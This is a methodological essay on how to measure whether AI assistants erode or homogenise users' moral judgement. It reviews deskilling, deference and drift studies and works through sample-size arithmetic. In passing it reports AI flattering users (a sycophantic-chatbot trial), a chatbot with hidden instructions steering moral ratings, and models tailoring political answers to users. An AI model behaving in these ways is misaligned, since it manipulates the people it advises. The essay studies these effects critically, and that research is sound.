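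Less practice may not lead to less skill. Adults make small moral decisions all day, such as whether to interrupt somebody or cover for a late colleague, and they make most of these without an assistant, which may be enough to maintain the skill. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) raises the possibility that people always delegate the same type of task first and lose that one skill, rather than declining generally. If Dana always has the assistant word unwelcome truths, for example, she might lose the ability to tell them herself. She could then do well on a test of moral reasoning and still be unable to talk to Marek. The same paper draws on Vallor to suggest, more hopefully, that people who lose technical skills may build up humanistic ones such as judgement.

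There is little direct evidence of moral deskilling. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that conceptual and narrative reviews dominate the literature on it.

*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) argues, in contrast, that an assistant can train its users' moral reasoning by showing them moral reasoning that is correct and convincing. It accepts that our moral faculties could atrophy if AI made our decisions. Like Landes and colleagues, it raises doubts about assistants that only apply the user's own principles. But if moral understanding takes practice, as Hills says, reading good arguments may not be enough.

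The evidence for training is also mostly indirect. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) describes three pilot studies of structured exercises for people who oversee AI, and reports that participants' moral reasoning improved. The studies suggest that training is feasible, but they don't test an assistant as the trainer. *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (2026) compared several personas for a moral assistant and rated a "Virtue Exemplar" the most suitable, but this doesn't show that anyone reasons better after using it.

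*Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026) reports a classroom experiment in which 90 students investigated climate change with an AI that asked questions instead of answering them. Their decision-making improved more than that of students who did the same inquiry without AI, and far more than that of students who had ordinary lessons. The students who most often checked the AI's claims against the sources improved the most, but this may be because keen students both check more and improve more. Decisions about climate policy involve values, but the study measured decision-making about a scientific issue rather than moral reasoning itself.

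### Taking the assistant away

Outside ethics, researchers have begun to measure what happens when people lose access to an assistant. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, 354 people worked on fractions, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar that already held the answers. After 12 problems, the sidebar disappeared without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used the AI solved 57% and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

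That gap is probably too large. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and the AI could help weak participants reach three. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of 163 people from the control group, but only 6 of 191 from the AI group. A second experiment with 667 people used a test beforehand instead, and lost about 12% of each group. The difference in problems solved shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

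How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, those who said they mainly got answers from it solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. This fits the case for an assistant that asks questions, but participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated. All these effects appeared after 10 to 15 minutes of use, so they may reflect a temporary reluctance to work rather than a lost skill.

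The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an example of change over months, a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. In the original colonoscopy study, the share of examinations that found a growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, so the drop was 6 percentage points, not 6%. Liu and colleagues class this evidence as correlational. Something else, such as the mix of patients, may have changed in those three months.

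Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, which is close to what deference means for moral verdicts. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, where a person hands over one defined task, like a sum to a calculator, and keeps control of the rest. Their 1,372 participants answered puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer and could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, compared with having no chatbot, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong.

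Across the three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it 73% of the time. Paying for correct answers and giving immediate feedback reduced this to 58%. The researchers count all of these cases as surrender, including any where someone checked the answer carefully and missed the trick. The method is also hard to apply to ethics, because nobody can plant a wrong answer to whether Dana should report Marek. Researchers could instead plant a flaw in the reasoning, such as citing a previous warning to Marek when Dana said he had none, and see whether she objects.

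A follow-up paper, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), also found that people with AI advice were less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they stood to gain from being accurate. This could matter for moral judgement, because staying undecided for a while is often reasonable with an ethical question. But the study's questions had correct answers, and the researchers chose them so that the AI was almost always wrong. Shaw and Nave's work also covers a single set of exposures, and they leave moral judgement and repeated use to future research.

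### Following people for weeks

Several studies have followed people for longer. *Tailored to you* had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The researchers excluded anyone who missed a session and fell short of their target of 1,140 people. Participants became slightly more willing to take the advice over the five days (by 0.08 standard deviations), but the study had no group without an AI, so they may only have been getting used to the procedure. The researchers planned the sample size to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations between groups. A drift of 0.02 standard deviations a month would take 15 months to reach that size.

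*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. It randomly assigned them to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day. By the end, people with the flattering version were almost as inclined to take personal questions to it as to close friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their social life than people with the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with others.

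The outcome nearest to moral reasoning was intellectual humility, which barely differed between the flattering and neutral groups (0.01 standard deviations). This is reassuring only about large, quick effects. Drift of 0.02 standard deviations a month would be about 0.014 after three weeks, and a trial with roughly 340 people in each group can't rule out effects ten times that size. Response shift could also affect self-rated humility, since flattery could change what people consider humble.

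Four-week studies have produced mixed results. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a trial by Fang and colleagues in which the assigned type of chatbot and conversation made no significant difference to the outcomes, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. A study without random assignment would have found only the second result, and readers might have blamed the chatbot for problems that had led people to use it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that talking to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days shifted participants' preferences about whom to confide in, even when they hadn't chosen AI support themselves.

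*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) is the closest parallel to a test of unaided judgement. People were better at rejecting false news during conversations with an AI, but over four weeks they got no better at spotting it alone. Passive agreement rose from 23.0% to 28.5% by the fourth week, while signs of independent thinking stayed around 7%. Moral judgement may not change in the same way, since moral verdicts are harder to check than headlines.

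None of these studies measures moral reasoning. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that most studies of AI-assisted decisions in general last a single session, and that the longer ones track whether people rely on AI appropriately, not whether they can still reason independently. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reports no known longitudinal evidence of a lasting decline in any kind of unassisted reasoning over several years.

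Two experiments retested moral verdicts after a delay. Lyu and colleagues found that arguments from a chatbot committed to one moral theory still influenced people's answers two weeks later. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong read short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, and rated how immoral each was from 1 to 9. A chatbot with hidden instructions then argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. Another chatbot discussed other scenarios without talking about morals. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants returned.

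Among those 47, the average rating for scenarios where the chatbot urged leniency fell from 7.48 to 6.98 after the conversation and to 6.81 two weeks later. The average for scenarios where it urged strictness, which it did for only 26 people, rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. The effect grew stronger over the two weeks according to the abstract, but the ratings right after the conversation did not differ significantly from those at the follow-up.

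The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, but extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people rate again (regression to the mean). The average first rating was 6.06. If repeated ratings had a correlation of 0.7, ratings that started at 7.48 would fall to about 7.05 without any chatbot, and ratings that started at 3.19 would rise to about 4.05. That would account for more than half of each shift. Teng and colleagues say they ruled out this explanation with additional analyses, but assigning the direction of the argument at random would have been a simpler safeguard. They also tested only one deliberate push per scenario, which is very different from a year of ordinary advice.

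### A year with different assistants

A better test would randomly assign people to one of three versions of an assistant for twelve months. One would be the normal product. A restricted version would help with spreadsheets and recipes but decline to discuss personal dilemmas. The third would ask questions about a dilemma without giving a verdict, which is the Socratic design that Landes and colleagues prefer. If Vallor is right, people with the restricted version should make better decisions on their own than people with the normal one. If an assistant can train moral reasoning, people with the questioning version should do better still.

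Ordinary users might have too few ethical conversations for this to matter. Going by the count of Claude conversations that includes ethics, relationships and career, someone who has 500 conversations a year would have 11 to 15 on those topics. The trial should therefore recruit people who already ask for personal advice often. Some people in the restricted group will use another chatbot, and others will ask someone they know. A short weekly questionnaire could record both, but the main analysis should compare the groups as the researchers assigned them, regardless of what people did afterwards. Otherwise it would have the problem that Fang and colleagues' results illustrate.

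Participants would judge unfamiliar dilemmas without help at the start and every three months. Each participant should get the dilemmas in a separate random order, so that one hard dilemma doesn't look like a decline in everyone at month nine. Five rounds of tests would also show whether a decline is sudden or steady, which tests only at the beginning and end couldn't. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) proposes that unaided performance holds up until delegation passes some threshold and then drops sharply, whereas theories of simple skill decay predict a steady decline.

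After the year, everyone would go without an assistant for four weeks and take a test on the first and last days. If the normal group does badly at first but catches up by the end, its members were out of the habit of making an effort. If they remain behind, they are more likely to have lost some skill.

The people who score the explanations shouldn't know each participant's group or the date of each explanation. Removing names may not be enough, because a year with a chatbot may change how people write. If Dana starts to mention "stakeholders", a scorer could guess her group. Participants could explain their decisions aloud, and an editor could put the transcripts into plain wording before scoring. The scorers should also guess each person's group, and if they are right more often than chance, the scoring isn't blind. Before anyone sees the results, the researchers should state which changes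 they will count as harmful, since a new verdict or a new reason can also be an improvement.

### Scoring moral reasoning

The best-known questionnaire is the Defining Issues Test, which the psychologist James Rest developed in the 1970s from Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral stages. Participants read a dilemma, rate the importance of 12 considerations, and rank the top four. They score higher when they favour principles and shared ideals over self-interest or simply following the rules. The test is cheap because a computer can score it, and researchers can compare new results with decades of earlier ones.

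The test is poorly suited to studying drift. It gives people considerations to choose from, but the relevant skill is thinking of them. Assistants often list considerations for their users, so heavy users may get good at ranking them but worse at coming up with their own. The scoring also assumes a view of what counts as progress. If Dana came to care less about loyalty and more about impartial principles, her score would probably rise, whether she had thought it through or absorbed it from the assistant. The test also relies on a small set of familiar dilemmas, which quickly become less useful when people see them every three months.

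Participants may also paste the test into a chatbot, and those with the normal assistant have the best opportunity. If a fifth of that group did so, and the chatbot's answers scored half a standard deviation higher than their own would have, the group's average would rise by 0.1 standard deviations, enough to hide five months of drift. The test includes some meaningless items to catch people who pick whatever sounds impressive, but a good language model will probably avoid them.

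Kohlberg's older interview method is more useful here. An interviewer presents a dilemma in person or on a supervised video call, asks for a decision and keeps asking why. This costs more and requires trained scorers, but participants have to produce their own reasons and can't easily get help. To detect drift, the scorers could ignore Kohlberg's stages and count the relevant facts, affected people and options that Dana comes up with. They could also record whether she changes her answer when the interviewer removes the fact it depended on, and how soon she gives up.

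The interviewer still tells her that there is a moral problem. To test whether she would notice one on her own, researchers could give her a routine task, such as checking a month of expenses that includes a false claim, and see whether she mentions it.

### How many people it would take

The number of participants depends mostly on how long the trial runs. If researchers test two equal groups at the beginning and end and compare the average change, each group needs

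n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2(1 − r) ÷ d²

Here d is the difference that has built up between the groups, in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between two tests of the same people. The 1.96 corresponds to the conventional 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The term 2(1 − r) is the variance of a person's change in score, so a more stable test needs fewer people.

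If one group drifts by 0.02 standard deviations a month and the comparison group doesn't drift, d is 0.06 after three months. If r is 0.7, n is 2 × 7.85 × 0.6 ÷ 0.0036, or about 2,600. After twelve months d is 0.24, and n falls to about 165. Making the trial four times as long cuts the number of people needed to a sixteenth, because the formula divides by d squared.

| Length of trial | Difference by the end | People per group if r = 0.7 | People per group if r = 0.5 |
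| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 0.06 | 2,600 | 4,400 |
| 6 months | 0.12 | 650 | 1,100 |
| 12 months | 0.24 | 165 | 270 |
| 24 months | 0.48 | 40 | 70 |

The last column matters because the correlation usually falls as the tests get further apart. People also drop out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and 439 of them (37%) answered again about a year later. At that rate, a twelve-month trial would have to start with about 445 people per group, or some 1,300 across all three versions of the assistant, to finish with 165 per group. Payment and regular contact should keep more people in. But those who depend most on an assistant may be the first to leave the restricted group, and a larger sample wouldn't correct the resulting bias.

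If people in the restricted group use other chatbots enough to drift half as fast as the normal group, this leakage halves d, and the trial needs four times as many participants. Testing everyone twice within a few days at both the start and the end would roughly halve the number needed, provided that a bad day on one test doesn't make a bad day on the next any more or less likely.

A trial of this kind estimates average drift, but by the same arithmetic it is very hard to tell whether Dana herself has drifted. With r at 0.7, her score would have to change by about 1.5 standard deviations before it was unlikely to be due to chance, which would take more than six years at 0.02 standard deviations a month. Weekly tests for two years would give about a three in four chance of detecting her drift, if she didn't tire of them or learn the answers. They still wouldn't show that the assistant had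 caused it, because she would also have become a team leader and lost a friend in those two years.

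## Measuring change across a whole population

It would take years of tests to show that Dana's own judgement had drifted, but an average over many people is much steadier than one person's scores. If thousands of people ask an assistant whether to report a colleague, and its advice leans one way, public opinion on informing may start to lean the same way. The size of the shift depends on three numbers:

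shift in opinion = share who consult × share whose verdict follows the advice × tilt of the advice

The tilt is the difference between how often the assistant recommends an option and how often the people who follow its advice would have chosen that option without it. Suppose half of these people would have decided to report the colleague anyway, and the assistant recommends reporting in 80% of their cases. The tilt is then 0.8 − 0.5, or 0.3. If 5% of the population consults an assistant on the question and 20% of those people follow the advice, opinion shifts toward reporting by 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.3 = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points.

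All three values are assumptions. The 5% has to be the share who ask about this kind of question, which must be well below the share who have ever asked for personal advice. The 20% is consistent with the results of the trolley experiment by Krügel and colleagues. The tilt is the hardest to estimate, because that requires knowing what users would have decided alone.

A survey is unlikely to pick up a shift of 0.3 points. If about half of the population holds the opinion, the number of respondents needed in each of two surveys, for an 80% chance of detecting a shift d, is

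n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ d²

With d at 0.003, n is about 436,000. Wider use makes the shift much easier to detect.

| Share who consult | Shift in opinion (points) | Respondents per survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.3 | 436,000 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 109,000 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 17,400 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 4,400 |

Pew's survey of 5,119 adults would be large enough only for the last row. The formula also leaves out people who hear the advice second-hand. If Dana repeats the assistant's argument to her sister and her sister adopts it, the true shift is larger than the formula gives, and a comparison of users with non-users would miss the sister's change of view.

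### Advice that cancels out

Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant whether to report a colleague. Without its advice, 500 would report. The advice is as random as a coin toss, and 200 people follow it whatever it is. Of those 200, 50 switch from reporting to keeping quiet and 50 switch the other way, so 500 people still report. A survey would find no change, although 200 people let the assistant decide and its advice changed what 100 of them did. The tilt is zero, so the formula gives zero no matter how many people consult the assistant and follow its advice.

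Real advice is inconsistent enough for this to matter. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models assign blame differently when the same dilemma is told from another point of view, or when the prompt changes whether the verdict or the explanation comes first. Small changes of wording had little effect. The instability was concentrated in borderline cases like Dana's.

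An assistant that mirrors its users can also leave the population's average opinion unchanged. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) had scripted users reveal their politics in small talk and then ask six AI systems about abortion. DeepSeek usually declined to take a position, but when it did take one, its average ranged from 0.09 to 8.21 depending on the user's politics, on a scale from 0 (most restrictive) to 10. If people on both sides became more certain of their views after such replies, opinion would become more polarised while the average stayed the same.

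To estimate the tilt, researchers would have to record people's own verdicts on their own questions, then ask the assistant those questions several times in the same people's words. Standard test dilemmas are a poor substitute, though they suggest that tilts exist. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found, using small samples of questions and answers, that companies' models differ systematically in the moral considerations they favour, and that more capable models are further from a human baseline. It also hypothesises that loyalty tends to conflict with honesty, which developers train for directly. If so, advice in cases like Dana's may lean towards reporting.

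### A rising trend with several explanations

Sharma and colleagues examined whether people were handing over more to Claude over time. Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited period, the researchers compared more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, month by month, from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential stayed below 10% but rose over the period, sharply around June 2025.

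The researchers don't attribute the rise to any single cause, such as people surrendering their judgement to AI. Different people may have started giving feedback. As models improve, fewer users complain about failed tasks, so other conversations make up more of the ratings. If fewer complaints were the only reason for the eight-point rise in the thumbs-up rate, the total number of ratings would have fallen by about a tenth. An unchanged number of flagged conversations would then have gone from, say, 5% of the total to 5.5%, which is too small a rise to explain a doubling.

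Users may also have become more willing to talk about their troubles. Signs of vulnerability rose substantially, and Sharma and colleagues doubt that people's lives became that much harder in a year. If a user mentions her divorce in 2025 but didn't in 2024, the rating model has more to flag, even if she relies on Claude no more than before.

The assistant also changed. The rise in the flagged share roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued gradually over several months. If the new models were the only cause, there should have been a sudden jump. Changes in the mix of topics explain only part of the rise. Conversations on the six riskiest topics became more common, but the flagged share also rose within those topics.

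Some of these explanations can be tested. Anthropic could replay opening messages from 2024 to the 2025 models, and messages from 2025 to the 2024 models, to see how much of the rise comes from the models' replies. It could also follow accounts that gave feedback throughout the period, which would remove the effect of newcomers. Neither test would show whether anyone's moral views had changed.

### Asking the public every year

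Repeated surveys of representative samples measure the public's views directly. Pollsters would put the same questions to a new random sample each year and record which assistants people use and what they ask about. Most long-running polls cover public controversies such as euthanasia, so pollsters would have to add the kinds of cases people bring to assistants, such as a colleague's false expense claims.

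Surveys can show that opinion changed, but not why. A fraud scandal in the news could shift opinion on reporting colleagues by far more than 0.3 points. Looking only at people who consult an assistant about such questions makes the expected effect easier to detect. Their opinion should shift by 6 points (0.20 × 0.3 = 0.06), which takes about 1,100 of them per survey to detect, or 22,000 respondents if 5% consult. But the group who consult changes from year to year. If the newcomers were already stricter, the group's average would become stricter even if nobody changed their mind.

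Interviewing the same people each year removes that problem and requires a smaller sample. If people's answers in two years have a correlation of 0.7, the survey needs about 131,000 respondents instead of 436,000. But some will drop out, and answering the same moral questions every year may make the rest think about them more than other people do.

As in a drift trial, some respondents may let an assistant answer for them. If 1% did so, and the assistant's answers had the same tilt of 0.3, the survey would show a shift of 0.3 points even if no one's views had changed. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) suggests that this is uncommon, but even a rare problem can obscure an effect this small. Interviewing some respondents in person would show whether assistants' answers are distorting the results.

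### Donated conversations

Researchers can also ask people to donate their conversations and answer a questionnaire. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) did this with users who obtained their records under the European right of access to personal data. The files give the time of each message and the model used, so researchers could see who was exposed to a particular model's advice and when.

Donated conversations can also date back to the day someone opened an account. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) collected 202,590 ChatGPT conversations from 1,252 users in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria. If 2.2% to 2.9% of these conversations concerned ethics, relationships or career, as in the Claude sample, there would be around 4,500 to 5,900 of them. Researchers could link these to surveys taken before and after the conversations to see whether people who received a certain kind of advice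 later moved towards it.

They could not show that the advice caused the change, because people who already lean towards reporting a colleague may phrase their questions so that the assistant agrees. The donors may also be unusual. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), a study of Character.AI users, 237 people donated their chats. People who had been using chatbots for longer or disclosed more about themselves were more likely to donate, while heavy users and people with higher well-being were less likely. The researchers modelled who donates and used the model to correct their results, but this works only if the model accounts for how donors differ from other users.

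By contrast, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* found that people who agreed to a follow-up donation used ChatGPT about as much as those who did not (medians of 0.252 and 0.259 conversations a day). The comparison covered only established users the researchers had already selected, so it can't show how donors differ from the public. It also compared only how much people used ChatGPT, and people with equally long histories may differ greatly in what they want to keep private.

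Dana can consent to donate her messages, but Marek has not agreed to let researchers read about his separation and his false claims. Most conversations about what someone owes another person will raise the same problem.

### Standard figures from the companies

Companies could spare researchers much of this trouble by publishing comparable rates every month. Useful figures would include the share of users who ask for guidance on an ethical decision, how often the assistant gives a verdict, and how often users object. Anthropic's figure of roughly 6% for personal guidance is a start, but it relies on one company's definition and covers two months.

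The companies would need to agree on definitions and keep the rating model fixed, or run the old and new models side by side when they replace it. They would also have to check a new sample by hand each time they measure, since a classifier's error rate can change when users start writing differently. Because old conversations get deleted, a company that doesn't calculate a rate at the time may never be able to calculate it later.

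Published rates would supply the first term of the formula, at least for one company's users. They can't supply the second, so Anthropic proposes following up with users through its interviewing tool. Because a company benefits from a flattering result, an outside auditor should be able to rerun the calculation. If a user starts taking her ethical questions to ChatGPT instead of Claude, Claude's rate falls and ChatGPT's rises, even though the population is handing over just as many ethical decisions.

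### Paying people to use an assistant or avoid it

Random assignment can separate the effect of using an assistant from differences in who chooses to use one. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to avoid AI assistants for either one day or 14 days. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services. After two weeks, the 14-day group was slightly less lonely than the one-day group (by 0.10 standard deviations) and reported meeting more people in person.

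The researchers did not measure moral judgement, but their study shows that the design is feasible and provides a little evidence of whom people would ask if not AI. In 7.7% of written answers about their social life, people in the 14-day group said they had turned to others for help or company they would normally have sought from AI. A similar trial could add a set of moral cases at little extra cost.

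Two weeks may be too short for moral questions, though, since someone who has 40 conversations in that time would have only about one on ethics, relationships or career. Among those who finished the study, 81% of the 14-day group fully complied, compared with 92% of the one-day group. More of the one-day group dropped out (26% against 14%), perhaps because their bonus was $5.71 instead of $80. The extension could detect ChatGPT messages sent from any device, but the researchers had to rely on self-reports for other assistants used on a phone. Self-reports may be unreliable. Two weeks after the study, the 14-day group reported using AI much less than the others, but account records shared by some participants showed no significant difference.

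Researchers can also encourage people to consult an assistant without requiring it. Suppose encouragement raises the share who ask an assistant about reporting a colleague from 20% to 50%, and asking shifts opinion by 6 points. The average opinion in the encouraged group then differs from the other group's by 0.30 × 6, or 1.8 points. Detecting that difference takes about 12,100 people in each group. Dividing the 1.8 points by the 30-point difference in use (0.30) recovers the 6-point effect of asking.

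That result applies only to people whose behaviour the encouragement changed. It also holds only if the encouragement affects opinions solely by changing AI use, and Zhao and colleagues' results cast doubt on this. If people who give up AI spend more time with friends, that time may change their moral views on questions they would never have put to ChatGPT.

### Bans, outages and staggered launches

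Sometimes a regulator or a technical failure cuts off everyone in a region from an assistant. Researchers can then compare how moral opinion changed in that region with how it changed elsewhere over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. The method requires that opinion in the two regions was following similar trends beforehand, and that someone was measuring it in both before anyone knew access would be lost.

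Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found a sizable but brief drop in output, because Italians got round the block. Those who did were probably the keener users, so the ban mostly removed ChatGPT from people who relied on it less. An outage is harder to evade but usually lasts only hours. It could show where people turn when they need an answer the same day, but it is unlikely to change their opinions.

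A staggered launch, in which some users get a tool before others, allows a longer comparison. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues studied one on Change.org, a petition website, in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025). Users in the United States, Britain and Canada got an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia did. During those weeks, access to the tool made the median petition about 54 words (49%) longer, but petitions were no more likely to attract signatures or comments.

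The study worked because every petition has a date and a country, and Australia's petitions had followed the same trends as the others beforehand. No comparable record exists for moral judgements, so a survey would have to be running in both places before the launch. Eleven weeks may also be too short for people to bring many ethical decisions to a new assistant. Australians could already use other AI tools, so the comparison measures only the effect of this one.

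### When a model's advice changes

An assistant's advice can change abruptly when its developer replaces the model. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) asked two OpenAI models 1,000 times each whether to divert the trolley in the trolley problem. GPT-4o answered yes 41.5% of the time and o1-mini 99.2%. When the question was whether to push a man off a bridge, GPT-4o never answered yes, while o1-mini did so 40.1% of the time and refused to answer in a third of cases.

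A change like this allows a more specific test than the other methods. If users follow the advice, their opinions should move in the same direction as the new model's, and further than the opinions of people who use other assistants. If the model's answers shift by 58 points and 20% of the people who ask follow them, the opinions of those who ask should move by about 12 points. Detecting that movement against a comparison group would take roughly 590 people from each group before the change and 590 after it.

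OpenAI offered both of these models at the same time, so users did not all switch together. Few people ask about trolley problems, so researchers would need a wide range of everyday cases. The new model will be stricter than the old one on some, more lenient on others, and the same on many. If the assistant influences its users, their opinions should change in the same direction as its advice on each case. A fraud scandal might make everybody stricter about expenses, but it is unlikely to also make one assistant's users more lenient about broken promises in the same month that its advice on promises became more lenient.

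Researchers have to measure the advice separately for different users. Timoneda compared Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July. With refusals counted as neutral, the average on abortion moved only from 5.10 to 4.72. But Grok 3 had agreed with both liberal and conservative users, while Grok 4.3 agreed only with conservatives. Researchers who looked only at the averages would have expected almost no effect, even though liberal users were getting quite different advice. Grok 3 can no longer be queried, so Timoneda could make the comparison only because he had saved the earlier conversations.

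Advice can also change without an announcement. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that one component of a model's yes-or-no bias halved over seven weeks, although the recorded model name stayed the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test by Kirgis and colleagues in which the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in ChatGPT-5's long conversations reversed within two months, also without a change of name. Researchers should therefore question the assistants every week and repeat each question often enough to tell a real change from the usual variation.

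Comparing people who chose a new model with people who didn't would undo much of the advantage. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) looked at 246 users who had tried GPT-4 after using GPT-3.5. When they switched, their writing changed noticeably and looked more like that of new users. But they chose when to switch, perhaps because they had a new kind of question. It is better to study a change a company imposes on everybody, and to wait a few weeks for the novelty to wear off. Even then, some users may leave because they dislike the new advice, so the analysis should count people under the assistant they used before the change.

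### Are moral views becoming more alike?

Homogenisation, a fall in the variety of moral views or reasons across people, can happen while the average stays the same. If half the people rated reporting Marek at 30 and half at 70, and they all moved to 50, the average would not change but the disagreement would be gone.

The obvious measure of variety in ratings is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. For yes-or-no verdicts, it adds no information because the share who say yes determines it. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 20, 5% of people consult an assistant, and a fifth of those adopt its rating, which equals the population's average. The standard deviation would fall only to 19.9. Detecting that change would take about 310,000 respondents per survey, assuming the ratings follow a bell curve, so measuring variety still requires a very large sample. If assistants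 mirror their users instead, the variance could rise.

Researchers can measure how varied people's reasons are with entropy, which is highest when mentions are spread evenly across the reasons. It is the sum of −p × log p over all reasons, where p is each reason's share of mentions. Dividing by the logarithm of the number of reasons sets the maximum at 1. Four reasons with 25% each score 1. If 70% of mentions go to fairness and 10% to each of the other three, the score is 0.68. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) applied entropy to a list of 60 values and found that humans explain their verdicts on dilemmas with a wider variety of values than language models do. This suggests that users might absorb a narrower range of values from the models, but doesn't show that they have.

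Entropy can miss one kind of homogenisation. Suppose each person gives one of four reasons, with a quarter of people giving each. After a year of using assistants that list every consideration, everybody gives all four. The entropy is 1 in both cases, but two people used to share a reason only a quarter of the time, and now any two give the same list. Researchers should therefore also compare the reasons given by pairs of people.

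Corpus and colleagues made this kind of comparison with text. They used a program to turn each petition into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its content, then calculated how similar the lists were for every pair of petitions from the same week and country. Access to the AI tool raised the average similarity by 0.056, or 23% of the previous average of 0.240.

That is good evidence that the tool made petitions more alike, but weak evidence about the people who wrote them. The researchers estimate that AI generated more than half of the petitions written with access to the tool. Someone who wants a safer crossing outside a school may get a draft that resembles thousands of others and still want the crossing for her own reasons. To learn whether the draft changed her reasons, a researcher would have to ask her about them later, aloud and without the tool. The experiments on biased writing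 suggestions make such a change plausible, but those suggestions argued for one side.

Speech better reflects what people have absorbed, since they usually talk without an assistant. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) compared the use in speech of words that ChatGPT favours with that of other words that had followed similar trends before its release. It estimated ChatGPT's influence from the gap that opened afterwards. This estimate depends on the comparison words being unaffected, so the researchers left out close synonyms and words that ChatGPT over- or underuses. But a manager may pick up ChatGPT's words without changing his ethical judgements, such as how he treats a false mileage claim.

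Similar words can also express opposite judgements, as in "I owe him my loyalty" and "I don't owe him my loyalty". And people can agree on a verdict for different reasons, as *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found when comparing human and model judgements. In a study of homogenisation, coders who don't know which participants used an assistant should therefore label each verdict and each reason before anyone calculates how similar they are.

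### A practical programme

The most informative study would have a company randomly choose which users get a new model first. Companies already run such tests. Change.org tested its writing tool this way for 26 weeks, but Corpus and colleagues had to leave those weeks out of their analysis because they didn't know which users had access. An independent survey team could agree with a company beforehand to interview users from both groups before the launch and again two or three months later. The team would ask about cases where the old and new models give different advice.

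If the advice given to two groups differs by 30 points and 20% of those who ask follow it, the opinions of those who ask should differ by 6 points. Detecting that difference requires about 650 people who ask in each group, if each person is interviewed before and after and the two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.7. If one in ten users asks about such cases, that means 6,500 users per group. Without a company's cooperation, researchers could compare users of different assistants when one of the assistants changes. They would need similar numbers, but because 6% of US adults use Claude, finding 6,500 Claude users in a random sample would mean screening more than 100,000 people.

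The second part would collect donated conversations from the people interviewed, to show who asked, what advice they got and whether they argued. The third would be a smaller trial within the same group, in which researchers pay some people to take their ethical questions elsewhere. Comparing two models shows how much the models' advice matters, but only this trial can show what happens when people ask a friend or nobody instead.

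No single party holds all the data. The company knows which model each account got, users can export their conversations, and the survey team has users' opinions. A university data archive or a national statistics office could join the three using a code number for each user, and let researchers work on the combined records without taking them away. OpenAI and MIT did part of this for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), linking users' answers to a short survey with automated labels of those users' conversations.

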